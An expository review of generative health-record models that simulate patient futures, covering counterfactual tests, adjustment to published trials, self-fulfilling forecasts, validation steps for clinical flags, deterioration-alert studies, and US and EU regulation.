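Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, altered patients' characteristics but not their treatment. They trained a 146-million-parameter model on University of Tokyo Hospital records up to the end of 2022 and tested it on 195 admissions for COVID-19 in 2023.

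For each admission, the researchers changed the patient's record to make the patient 5, 10 or 15 years older, or to raise one of two blood test results. C-reactive protein (CRP) rises with inflammation, and creatinine rises when the kidneys fail. The model then simulated the next seven days 256 times for each version of the patient. Nobody can observe what would have happened to an older version of a real patient, so the researchers checked whether three outcomes moved in the direction medical knowledge suggests. One outcome was the use of remdesivir, an antiviral drug that guidelines said to use cautiously in patients with weak kidneys.

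| Change | Remdesivir use | Death in hospital | Stay of more than 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 years older | No consistent change (expected to rise) | Rose, most clearly at 15 years | No consistent change (expected to rise) |
| CRP higher by 50 to 200 mg/L | Rose, as expected | Rose, as expected | Rose, as expected |
| Creatinine higher by 1 to 5 mg/dL | Fell, as expected | Rose, as expected | Rose, but within the range of chance |

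Seven of the nine outcomes moved as expected. The researchers suggest that the other two may also be correct, since the patients were already old and infection rules required even patients with mild cases to stay for a set time. That may be so, but the check is weak if results that contradict the expectation can also count as correct.

The checks tested only whether risks moved in the right direction, so a model that doubled the risk of death when it should have raised it by a tenth would have passed. The researchers also say they compared the simulated rates with those of the real patients. A model that overstated every patient's risk of death would therefore seem to respond correctly to any change for the worse. It would be fairer to compare the altered patients with simulations of the same patients unaltered. The researchers probably had the data to do this, because their total of 622,592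 simulations is exactly the number needed to cover both versions.

Even a perfect score would not show that the model can predict treatment effects. Raising CRP in a record tests whether the model can predict what happens to patients with more inflammation, which is ordinary forecasting. The remdesivir results show how confounding would arise. The model learned that doctors prescribe the drug more often when CRP is high, so inserting a remdesivir token could raise the predicted risk of death because the model associates the drug with severe inflammation.

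Akagi and colleagues left out drug choices for this kind of reason, explaining that simulating them would require robust causal modelling and that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate such simulations. They also changed only one value at a time, which can produce unrealistic patients. A patient whose creatinine rises by 5 mg/dL while the rest of the record shows healthy kidneys may resemble nobody in the training data. Less cautiously, they suggest that showing patients their higher mortality at older ages could encourage them to start treatment sooner. That advice would need evidence that earlier treatment helps, which a simulation of ageing can't provide.

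### Adjusting simulated patients to published trials

Randomized trials avoid confounding by indication because patients are assigned to treatments at random. But their published reports usually give only summary statistics, such as the average age and the share of patients alive after a year. *FRESH* (Fuller, Bertolini and colleagues, 2026), from the company Unlearn.AI, describes a way to adjust simulated patients until they match such statistics.

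The method has two stages. It first gives each simulated patient a weight, so that the weighted group matches the trial's participants in age, sex, fitness and other reported characteristics. It then changes the outcome probabilities as little as possible while making the group's results match the published ones. For a patient with characteristics *x* and an outcome *y*, the adjusted probability is

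*K**(*y* | *x*) ∝ *K₀*(*y* | *x*) × exp(Σⱼ *λⱼ* *fⱼ*(*y*))

*K₀* is the model's original probability, and each *fⱼ* marks one published result, such as survival to 12 months. The program adjusts the numbers *λⱼ* until all the totals match.

Suppose a model gives half of the patients an 80% chance of surviving for a year and the other half a 40% chance. The average is 60%, but the trial reported 46%. When that average is the only target, the formula multiplies every patient's odds of survival by the same factor. Halving the odds turns 80% into 67% and 40% into 25%, which brings the average to 46%. The average now matches the trial, but the difference between the two groups still comes from the model.

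Fuller and colleagues used the method to compare two drug combinations for advanced pancreatic cancer. Median survival was 11.1 months with FOLFIRINOX in the PRODIGE-4 trial and 8.5 months with gemcitabine plus nab-paclitaxel in the MPACT trial. Each trial compared its combination with gemcitabine alone, so neither randomized patients between the two combinations. MPACT also accepted older and less fit patients, which could explain part of the roughly 80-day gap.

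Their model was a transformer trained on data from more than 300,000 genetic tests of tumours, some linked to treatments and outcomes. After matching simulated patients to each trial, the researchers reweighted the MPACT group to resemble the PRODIGE-4 participants, which raised the group's median survival from 257 to 284 days. According to the model, differences between the patients therefore explain 27 days of the gap, leaving 52 days.

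Those 52 days measure the benefit of FOLFIRINOX only if no other difference between the trials affected survival. The trials could have differed in supportive care or in a tumour marker that neither the matching nor the model took into account. Randomization within each trial does not help, because the comparison is between trials. Fuller and colleagues state this condition and add that their method cannot show whether it holds.

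Chance alone could also explain the result. The estimated death rate was 13% lower with FOLFIRINOX (hazard ratio 0.867), but the 95% interval ran from 29% lower to 8% higher. Two randomized trials reported in 2025, with 527 and 160 patients, found longer median survival with gemcitabine plus nab-paclitaxel. They used a modified form of FOLFIRINOX in different populations, so they don't directly refute the simulated result, but they are a good reason not to base treatment choices on it.

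In the second case study, the researchers used two older trials to predict how 243 patients with a mutated form of colorectal cancer would fare on standard chemotherapy in a recent trial, BREAKWATER. The trial's outcomes were already public, but the forecast did not use them. It put median survival at 14.5 months, and the actual figure was 15.1. Across 11 measures of survival and disease progression, the forecast was roughly right, falling within the trial's 95% interval 8 times, but it was too confident, because its own interval contained the published value only 3 times.

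From 12 months on, the forecast understated survival by 5 to 7 percentage points, probably partly because 100 of the 139 patients who had further treatment received drugs against the mutation. Those drugs did not exist when the older trials ran, so matching the trials' results cannot capture the drugs' effects. The forecast also does not test a treatment effect, because it covers only patients on standard care.

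### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also change the outcome by changing the patient's care. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two medical examples. A readmission warning can lead staff to prevent the readmission, which makes the forecast wrong. In the other example, doctors may withdraw life support because of a forecast of death, and the patient then dies as predicted.

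In a hypothetical group of 1,000 discharged patients, half have a 30% risk of readmission, half have a 10% risk, and a model predicts both risks correctly. Nurses telephone everyone in the high-risk half, which cuts that group's risk to 15%. An analyst who later compares the predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk. If the hospital then recalibrates the model to predict 15% for the high-risk group, and nurses call only patients with a predicted risk above 20%, the calls will stop and the group's risk will return to 30%.

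The opposite case is more dangerous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the centre decides to treat only those with the longest predicted survival. Its model predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, and correctly predicts worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops giving it to the patients it would have helped.

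With invented numbers, suppose there are 500 patients of each kind. In patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. The table sets this example beside the nurses' calls:

| Use of the forecast | Bad outcomes before | Bad outcomes after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
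| Nurses call high-risk patients | 200 readmissions | 125 readmissions | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Centre withholds radiotherapy from patients with poor forecasts | 500 deaths | 600 deaths | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A hospital that monitored only AUROC would probably drop the model that helped patients, because it now ranks them worse, and keep the model that led to 100 more deaths, because it ranks them better.

Calibration does show that something changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But good calibration doesn't show that the model helped. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after doctors start using it only if it left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment has no effect. Either way, using the model made no difference to patients' outcomes. The proof assumes one yes-or-no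 patient characteristic, an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody, and a single model that is never updated. If the cancer centre retrained its model on the new records, the forecast for fast-growing tumours would fall to 20%. The model would be well calibrated again, and withholding radiotherapy would look even more reasonable.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example for ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted survival is below 10%, including people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Their survival may then fall because they no longer receive it. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital will have no record of that improvement.

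Human forecasts can have the same effect, so the records used to train these models may already contain self-fulfilling predictions. *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of decisions after severe brain injury, reports that doctors often withdraw treatment within days of admission, even though early forecasts are very uncertain. In one study it cites, 14.5% of patients who arrived with the lowest possible coma score had a favourable outcome six months later. A model trained on records from a hospital that withdraws treatment early will simulate many deaths for such patients, and some of those deaths will reflect the hospital's practice rather than the injury.

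*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, or separating out decisions that doctors made without seeing a forecast. With less weight on those outcomes, the model would learn less about patients with the poorest forecasts, who are most of those affected and the ones it most needs to learn about. Both remedies require the record to show which forecast, if any, the doctor saw. The timelines of ETHOS and Comet have no token for this, so a model retrained on them could not separate the deaths that a forecast helped to cause from those that it only predicted.

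## Deciding whether an estimate may be used in care

Before a hospital acts on simulated futures, it has to know whether the share containing an outcome is close enough to patients' real risk. Bedi, Fries and Shah (2026) argue that nobody should assume that it is without testing, in their *Nature Medicine* commentary *How to interpret ‘zero-shot’ results from generative EHR models*.

### Simulators and predictors

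These models are called simulators because the frequencies they produce describe simulated patients. In an example written for Stanford HAI, 60 of 100 simulated futures contain a readmission, so the model reports a 60% risk. If only 30% of such patients are actually readmitted, the hospital will overtreat many people. If the model instead underestimates the risk, the hospital will miss patients who need help.

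They place today's record models roughly between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models from 2019 and 2020. ChatGPT came later, after a large increase in scale and further training on human feedback. Record models probably can't grow in the same way. At Comet's best ratio of 1,000 tokens per parameter, a record model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need over 1,000 times as many tokens as Comet's data contain.

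Bedi and colleagues propose five tests:

- Developers should report results for rare and common events separately. If a model correctly forecasts 950 of 1,000 common events and 5 of 50 rare ones, its overall score is 91%, although it misses nine rare events in ten.
- They should check calibration.
- They should report how often the model fails to complete a timeline.
- They should audit the model for shortcuts, such as discharge codes that reveal the outcome.
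- They should test it on a fundamentally different population without retraining it.

A hospital can run all five on existing records, but none of them compares the model with a simpler one or shows whether patients do better when staff act on its estimates.

### The developers' case

Waxler and colleagues base their case for Comet on its breadth, since one set of simulated futures can answer many questions without a new model for each. Epic adds that Comet beat individual models in a majority of the 78 tasks. It won 42, but 18 of those wins come from the uneven comparison on similar diseases.

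The case for using a model's estimate is most persuasive for questions that nobody has studied. A patient with three uncommon diseases may not fit any trial or published risk score. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, told customers that the model could present possible answers "even when there's no published study to review".

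But nobody has checked the model's estimate for such a question either, and a doctor can't tell a good estimate from a bad one by looking at it. Comet, for example, forecasts alcoholic liver disease well but doesn't forecast acute pancreatitis well, and both risks would appear on the screen in the same format.

Bedi and colleagues' objection also applies to task-specific models, whose predicted risks can be wrong at a new hospital. It applies less strongly because developers fitted those models to real outcomes for the question at hand. Simulated frequencies are sometimes right, as they were in the week-ahead results from Tokyo. A hospital can't tell from either general position whether it can use a particular estimate, so it has to test each outcome and horizon.

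Testing a broad model takes less work per question, because a hospital can simulate thousands of past patients once and use the same simulations to check the model's estimates for any number of questions against what happened. The software could then withhold estimates for every question on which the model proved inaccurate. For rare diseases, though, one hospital may have too few past cases to show whether the estimates are accurate.

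### What a flag means when the disease is rare

Suppose a clinic wants to use a model to flag patients for a cancer work-up, and 1% of its 10,000 patients have cancer. The model's sensitivity is 80%, so it flags 80% of the patients with cancer. Its specificity is 90%, so it leaves 90% of the others unflagged.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |
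| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 1,070 flagged patients, or 7.5%, have the disease. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the share would be 0.8%. Raising the specificity to 99% at the original prevalence would increase the share to 45%. Most flags would still be false alarms because healthy patients far outnumber those with the disease.

Whether 7.5% is high enough depends on what the work-up does to people. Let *B* be the benefit of a work-up for a patient who has the disease and *H* the harm for one who doesn't. The threshold probability *t* is the risk at which the two balance:

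*t* × *B* = (1 − *t*) × *H*, so *H*/*B* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

If doctors and patients would accept 20 work-ups to find one cancer, *t* is 5%, and each false alarm cancels 1/19 of the benefit of finding a case. Net benefit subtracts the false alarms at that rate:

net benefit = true positives/*N* − (false positives/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

For the clinic, this is 80/10,000 − (990/10,000) × 1/19, or 0.0028. The flags are worth as much as finding 28 cancers per 10,000 patients with no false alarms. The next table gives the same calculation at other thresholds, both for the flags and for working up every patient. It leaves out working up nobody, which always scores zero.

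| Threshold probability | Net benefit of the flags, per 10,000 patients | Net benefit of working up everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | −102 |
| 5% | 28 | −421 |
| 10% | −30 | −1,000 |

At a threshold of 10%, the clinic would do better to ignore the model. The flags have a positive net benefit only while the threshold is below 7.5%, the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In a full decision curve analysis, the analyst also varies the model's cut-off with the threshold and plots other models on the same graph.

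Poor calibration causes harm when a risk cut-off determines who gets a work-up. If the model doubles every risk, a 5% cut-off flags patients whose real risk is only 2.5%, and for them the work-up does more harm than good. The AUROC would be unchanged. Sampling error causes further mistakes. With 100 simulated futures, a patient whose probability under the model is 3% has an 18% chance of reaching the 5% cut-off.

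### How much error each use can tolerate

Epic (2026) intends its model for uses ranging from personalized care to hospital resource planning. An error that hardly matters for one use can be serious for another.

A bed planner needs only the total number of admissions. If each of 300 emergency patients has a 20% risk of admission, the hospital should expect 60 admissions, though the actual number will typically differ by about 7 through chance alone. Errors in individual risks mostly cancel if some are too high and others too low. If every risk is overestimated by two percentage points, the hospital will plan for six beds too many, and staff can correct the forecast within days.

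In screening, each error affects a particular patient, so the errors don't cancel out. Still, the work-up usually identifies false alarms, and patients who aren't flagged keep their usual care. The risk is that doctors will be reassured when a patient isn't flagged, even though the model doesn't flag 20 of the clinic's 100 patients with cancer.

Decisions about life support leave almost no room for error. Suppose a team would consider withdrawing treatment only if the risk of death were at least 99%. Of 1,000 patients at exactly that risk, 10 would survive with treatment, but if the real risk were 95%, 50 would survive. Withdrawing treatment from all of them would then cause five times as many avoidable deaths, though a four-point error would be trivial for bed planning. Estimating the model's own probability precisely enough also takes more simulations, because a patient with a 97% probability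 of death under the model has about a 5% chance that all 100 simulated futures end in death.

Such forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, so the hospital might never notice the mistake. Given the current evidence, hospitals should not use simulated futures to decide these cases. At most, the forecasts could prompt a doctor to ask about a patient's wishes, which does little harm if the forecast is wrong.

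### A procedure for cancer flags

The steps below are for a hospital that wants to flag patients for a pancreatic cancer work-up, and those that need the fewest resources come first. The team should set each stopping rule before seeing any results.

1. Write down which patients the model will assess, when, over what horizon, what the work-up involves, and the threshold probability (say, 5%). Stop if nobody can name what a flag would change, or if the clinic lacks the scanner time.
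2. Simulate past patients and count the futures that reach the horizon. Calculate each risk twice, first treating unfinished futures as free of cancer and then as containing it. Stop if the choice moves many patients across the 5% line.
3. Measure the results for this cancer alone, at its real prevalence, in patients with no earlier code for it. Stop if a task-specific model, or a simple rule using age, weight loss and new diabetes, does as well.
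4. Check calibration near 5%, recalibrate on local patients, and test again on others. Stop if 5% or fewer of the newly flagged patients have the disease, or if the risks remain clearly wrong for one sex, age band or ethnic group.
5. Remove scans, tumour marker tests and specialist referrals from the histories. Stop if the useful flags disappear, because the model was then mostly finding patients whose doctors already suspected cancer.
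6. Repeat the test at other hospitals and on later years without retraining. Exclude any hospital where the net benefit is not positive.
7. Run the model on live records without showing staff the results. Stop if its performance drops, for example because codes that were present in the old records arrive too late in practice.
8. Randomly assign clinics to use the flags or not. Stop if the flags don't reduce deaths or serious illness, or if the harms of extra scans and biopsies outweigh the gain.

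Duke University's health system took the seventh step with a model for patients who suddenly get worse in hospital. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, tested the model prospectively through 2024 before it went live in May 2025. It updates each patient's risk estimate every 20 minutes. After an alert, it sends no more alerts for that patient for six hours.

The fourth and seventh steps need more patients than one might expect. If 80 of 1,070 flagged patients have cancer, the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 9%, which is above the 5% threshold. With 100 flagged patients and 7 or 8 cancers, the interval would run from roughly 3% to 15%, which includes the threshold, so the hospital couldn't tell whether to continue.

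Survival after diagnosis is the wrong measure in the last step. If a patient dies at 70 whether doctors find the cancer at 69 or at 68, the earlier diagnosis raises recorded survival from one year to two without extending the patient's life. A trial should therefore count deaths from its start among everyone in each group of clinics.

### Curiosity before its planned release

Curiosity is the new name for Comet, so the published Comet results are also evidence about Curiosity. But Epic intends to improve this family of models with more data and more kinds of data, so a hospital should ask which version produced a given result and repeat its tests when the version changes.

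In August 2026, Epic said that 20 healthcare organizations were working to validate Curiosity. Fierce Healthcare also reports that Epic plans to build the model into its record software in March 2027 and offer it to any organization that contributes to Cosmos. Epic has 43.7% of the American market for acute-care record software, so an undetected error could reach many hospitals at once.

An advantage of using the model only at contributing organizations is that their records will be much like its training data. For the same reason, validation at those organizations would provide little evidence of how well the model works at hospitals outside Cosmos. Even within Cosmos, the model can be poorly calibrated at one health system despite good average results across hundreds of them.

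Epic promises to evaluate Curiosity case by case before it enters daily use in any workflow. Separate evaluations matter because Comet's results varied widely among the outcomes Epic names. Comet predicted readmission better than the trained comparison models but usually did worse on heart attack and stroke, and its pancreatic cancer test did not measure false alarms in an ordinary clinic.

A study by researchers at Yale adds a direct test of Curiosity. *Post-ED Trajectory Prediction in Abdominal Pain with a Generative Medical Event Model* covers 3,000 adults whom emergency departments sent home after abdominal pain in 2022. The researchers drew them at random from 150,030 eligible patients, none of whom were in the training set. They compared Curiosity with a separate XGBoost model for each task:

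| Measure over 30 days | Curiosity | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for a return that ends in admission | 0.83 (0.79 to 0.87) | 0.70 (0.65 to 0.75) |
| PR-AUC for the same outcome (prevalence 4.1%) | 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) | 0.13 (0.09 to 0.19) |
| Correct choice among 36 possible courses of care | 45.9% | 41.0% |

This is a substantial lead on an important outcome, though only about 123 patients had it. Curiosity's PR-AUC is nine times that of random guessing. The lead in forecasting the whole course of care is much smaller, at five percentage points.

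The researchers also report good calibration. Over 45 transitions between one event and the next, the median gap between simulated and observed probabilities was 1.3 percentage points. Half of the gaps were larger, and even 1.3 points is a large error for a transition with a probability of 2%. The check also appears to compare frequencies for the whole group, so a model could pass it and still misestimate risk for the patients ranked highest, whom a hospital would call first.

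The visits date from 2022, while Comet's training data run to April 2025. If this version of Curiosity learned from the same years, the study tested it on new patients but not on a new period. The study is strong enough to justify a silent run on live records, but it doesn't show that calling high-risk patients would prevent admissions.

### Testing a forecast together with a response

The best evidence on that kind of question concerns older, task-specific models. One of these, Epic's Deterioration Index, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will soon get much worse. In 2026, Thomas Nahass and colleagues published a study in *NEJM AI* of its use at 11 New Jersey hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes the study.

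The software recalculates each score every 15 minutes. When a score passes 60, the software sends an alert to the phones of the rapid response team, whose critical care staff can assess the patient at the bedside. It withholds alerts for patients who already receive intensive or comfort care or who had another recent alert, according to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

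The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients. After the programme began, the share of their stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Part of the fall in deaths probably reflects a change in the patients. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures, but by 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, the adjusted drop would bring the rate to 19.8%, a fall of 3.3 percentage points instead of 4.5.

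The study compared two periods, and staffing or treatment may also have changed between them, so it can't prove that the alerts caused the reduction, although Pennic writes that it did. The group was also defined by a score that draws on nursing assessments. If training led nurses to record more problems, milder cases would pass 60 and lower the group's death rate without anyone being saved. The researchers credit the whole programme, including staff education, rather than the score alone.

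*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, published in 2024, uses a design that handles such changes better. At one academic hospital, an alert from the same index prompted nurses and doctors to review the patient together. The researchers compared patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it, who were almost equally ill but triggered no alert. Escalations, which include rapid response calls and transfers to intensive care, were 10.4 percentage points less common among patients just above the threshold. The result applies only to patients near the threshold.

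Rapid response calls went up in New Jersey, while escalations, which include such calls, went down at the academic hospital. Both can be good results, because the alert in New Jersey summoned the response team, and the alert at the academic hospital went to ward staff, who could act before the team was needed. The same score led to different care, so a hospital can't infer a forecast's effect from its AUROC or from results at a hospital that responds differently.

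Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence on whether using an estimate helps patients, and hospitals can run them. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions, in which some units used an early warning system that analysed nurses' documentation. In those units, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

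That trial also makes the results of a shortcut audit harder to interpret. Nurses' entries probably reflect their worry about a patient, so an audit might flag them as a sign of what staff already suspect. But the doctor who can change the treatment may not know about the nurse's worry, and an alert to that doctor may save lives. Whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on who receives the forecast and what that person already knows.

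Tests of a response should also count its harms. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, a before-and-after study of another Epic model, measures antibiotic use as well as deaths and long stays, since false alarms can lead doctors to give antibiotics to patients who don't need them.

### Rules in the United States

In the United States, the law decides first whether the software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from 29 January 2026 that replaced a version issued on 6 January. The guidance doesn't bind anyone, but the FDA bases it on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which does. Decision support software falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) also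 discusses:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

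The third criterion used to exclude most patient-specific risk estimates, because the FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a specific diagnostic or treatment output. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the 2026 guidance drops that statement. The FDA also says that it will not enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, but it can withdraw this policy later.

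Some software that estimates risk is regulated as a medical device. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* summarizes an FDA example in which software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data, such as blood pressure and smoking, can fall outside the device rules. The software would become a device if it added unvalidated inputs or predicted an imminent event. On that reasoning, a model that warns of collapse in the next few hours would need to follow the device rules, while one that estimates the two-year risk of heart failure might not.

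For a generative record model, the fourth criterion looks hardest to meet. A doctor can read the simulated futures but can't tell from them why admission appeared in 12 of 100 rather than 5. The inputs also include thousands of codes, and nobody has validated the influence of each one. Software for patients or caregivers cannot use this exemption. Software for bed planning is easier to exempt because the Cures Act separately excludes software for hospital administration.

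If a product meets all four criteria, the FDA doesn't review it before sale. The hospital may then be the only party outside the company to check whether the predicted event happens to about 12% of the patients given a 12% estimate.

### Rules in the European Union

European law is stricter. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organization has to assess it before sale.

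The AI Act adds duties on matters such as training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk, including AI medical devices that need independent assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postpones those duties. According to the European Parliament, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

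The later date therefore applies to most software that gives doctors an estimate of a patient's risk. The earlier date applies to the uses that the AI Act lists by name. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the list includes access to essential services, which under the Act covers the triage of emergency patients.

The legal treatment of medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, and Taylor Wessing (2026) expects the revision of those rules to settle how the two laws apply together.
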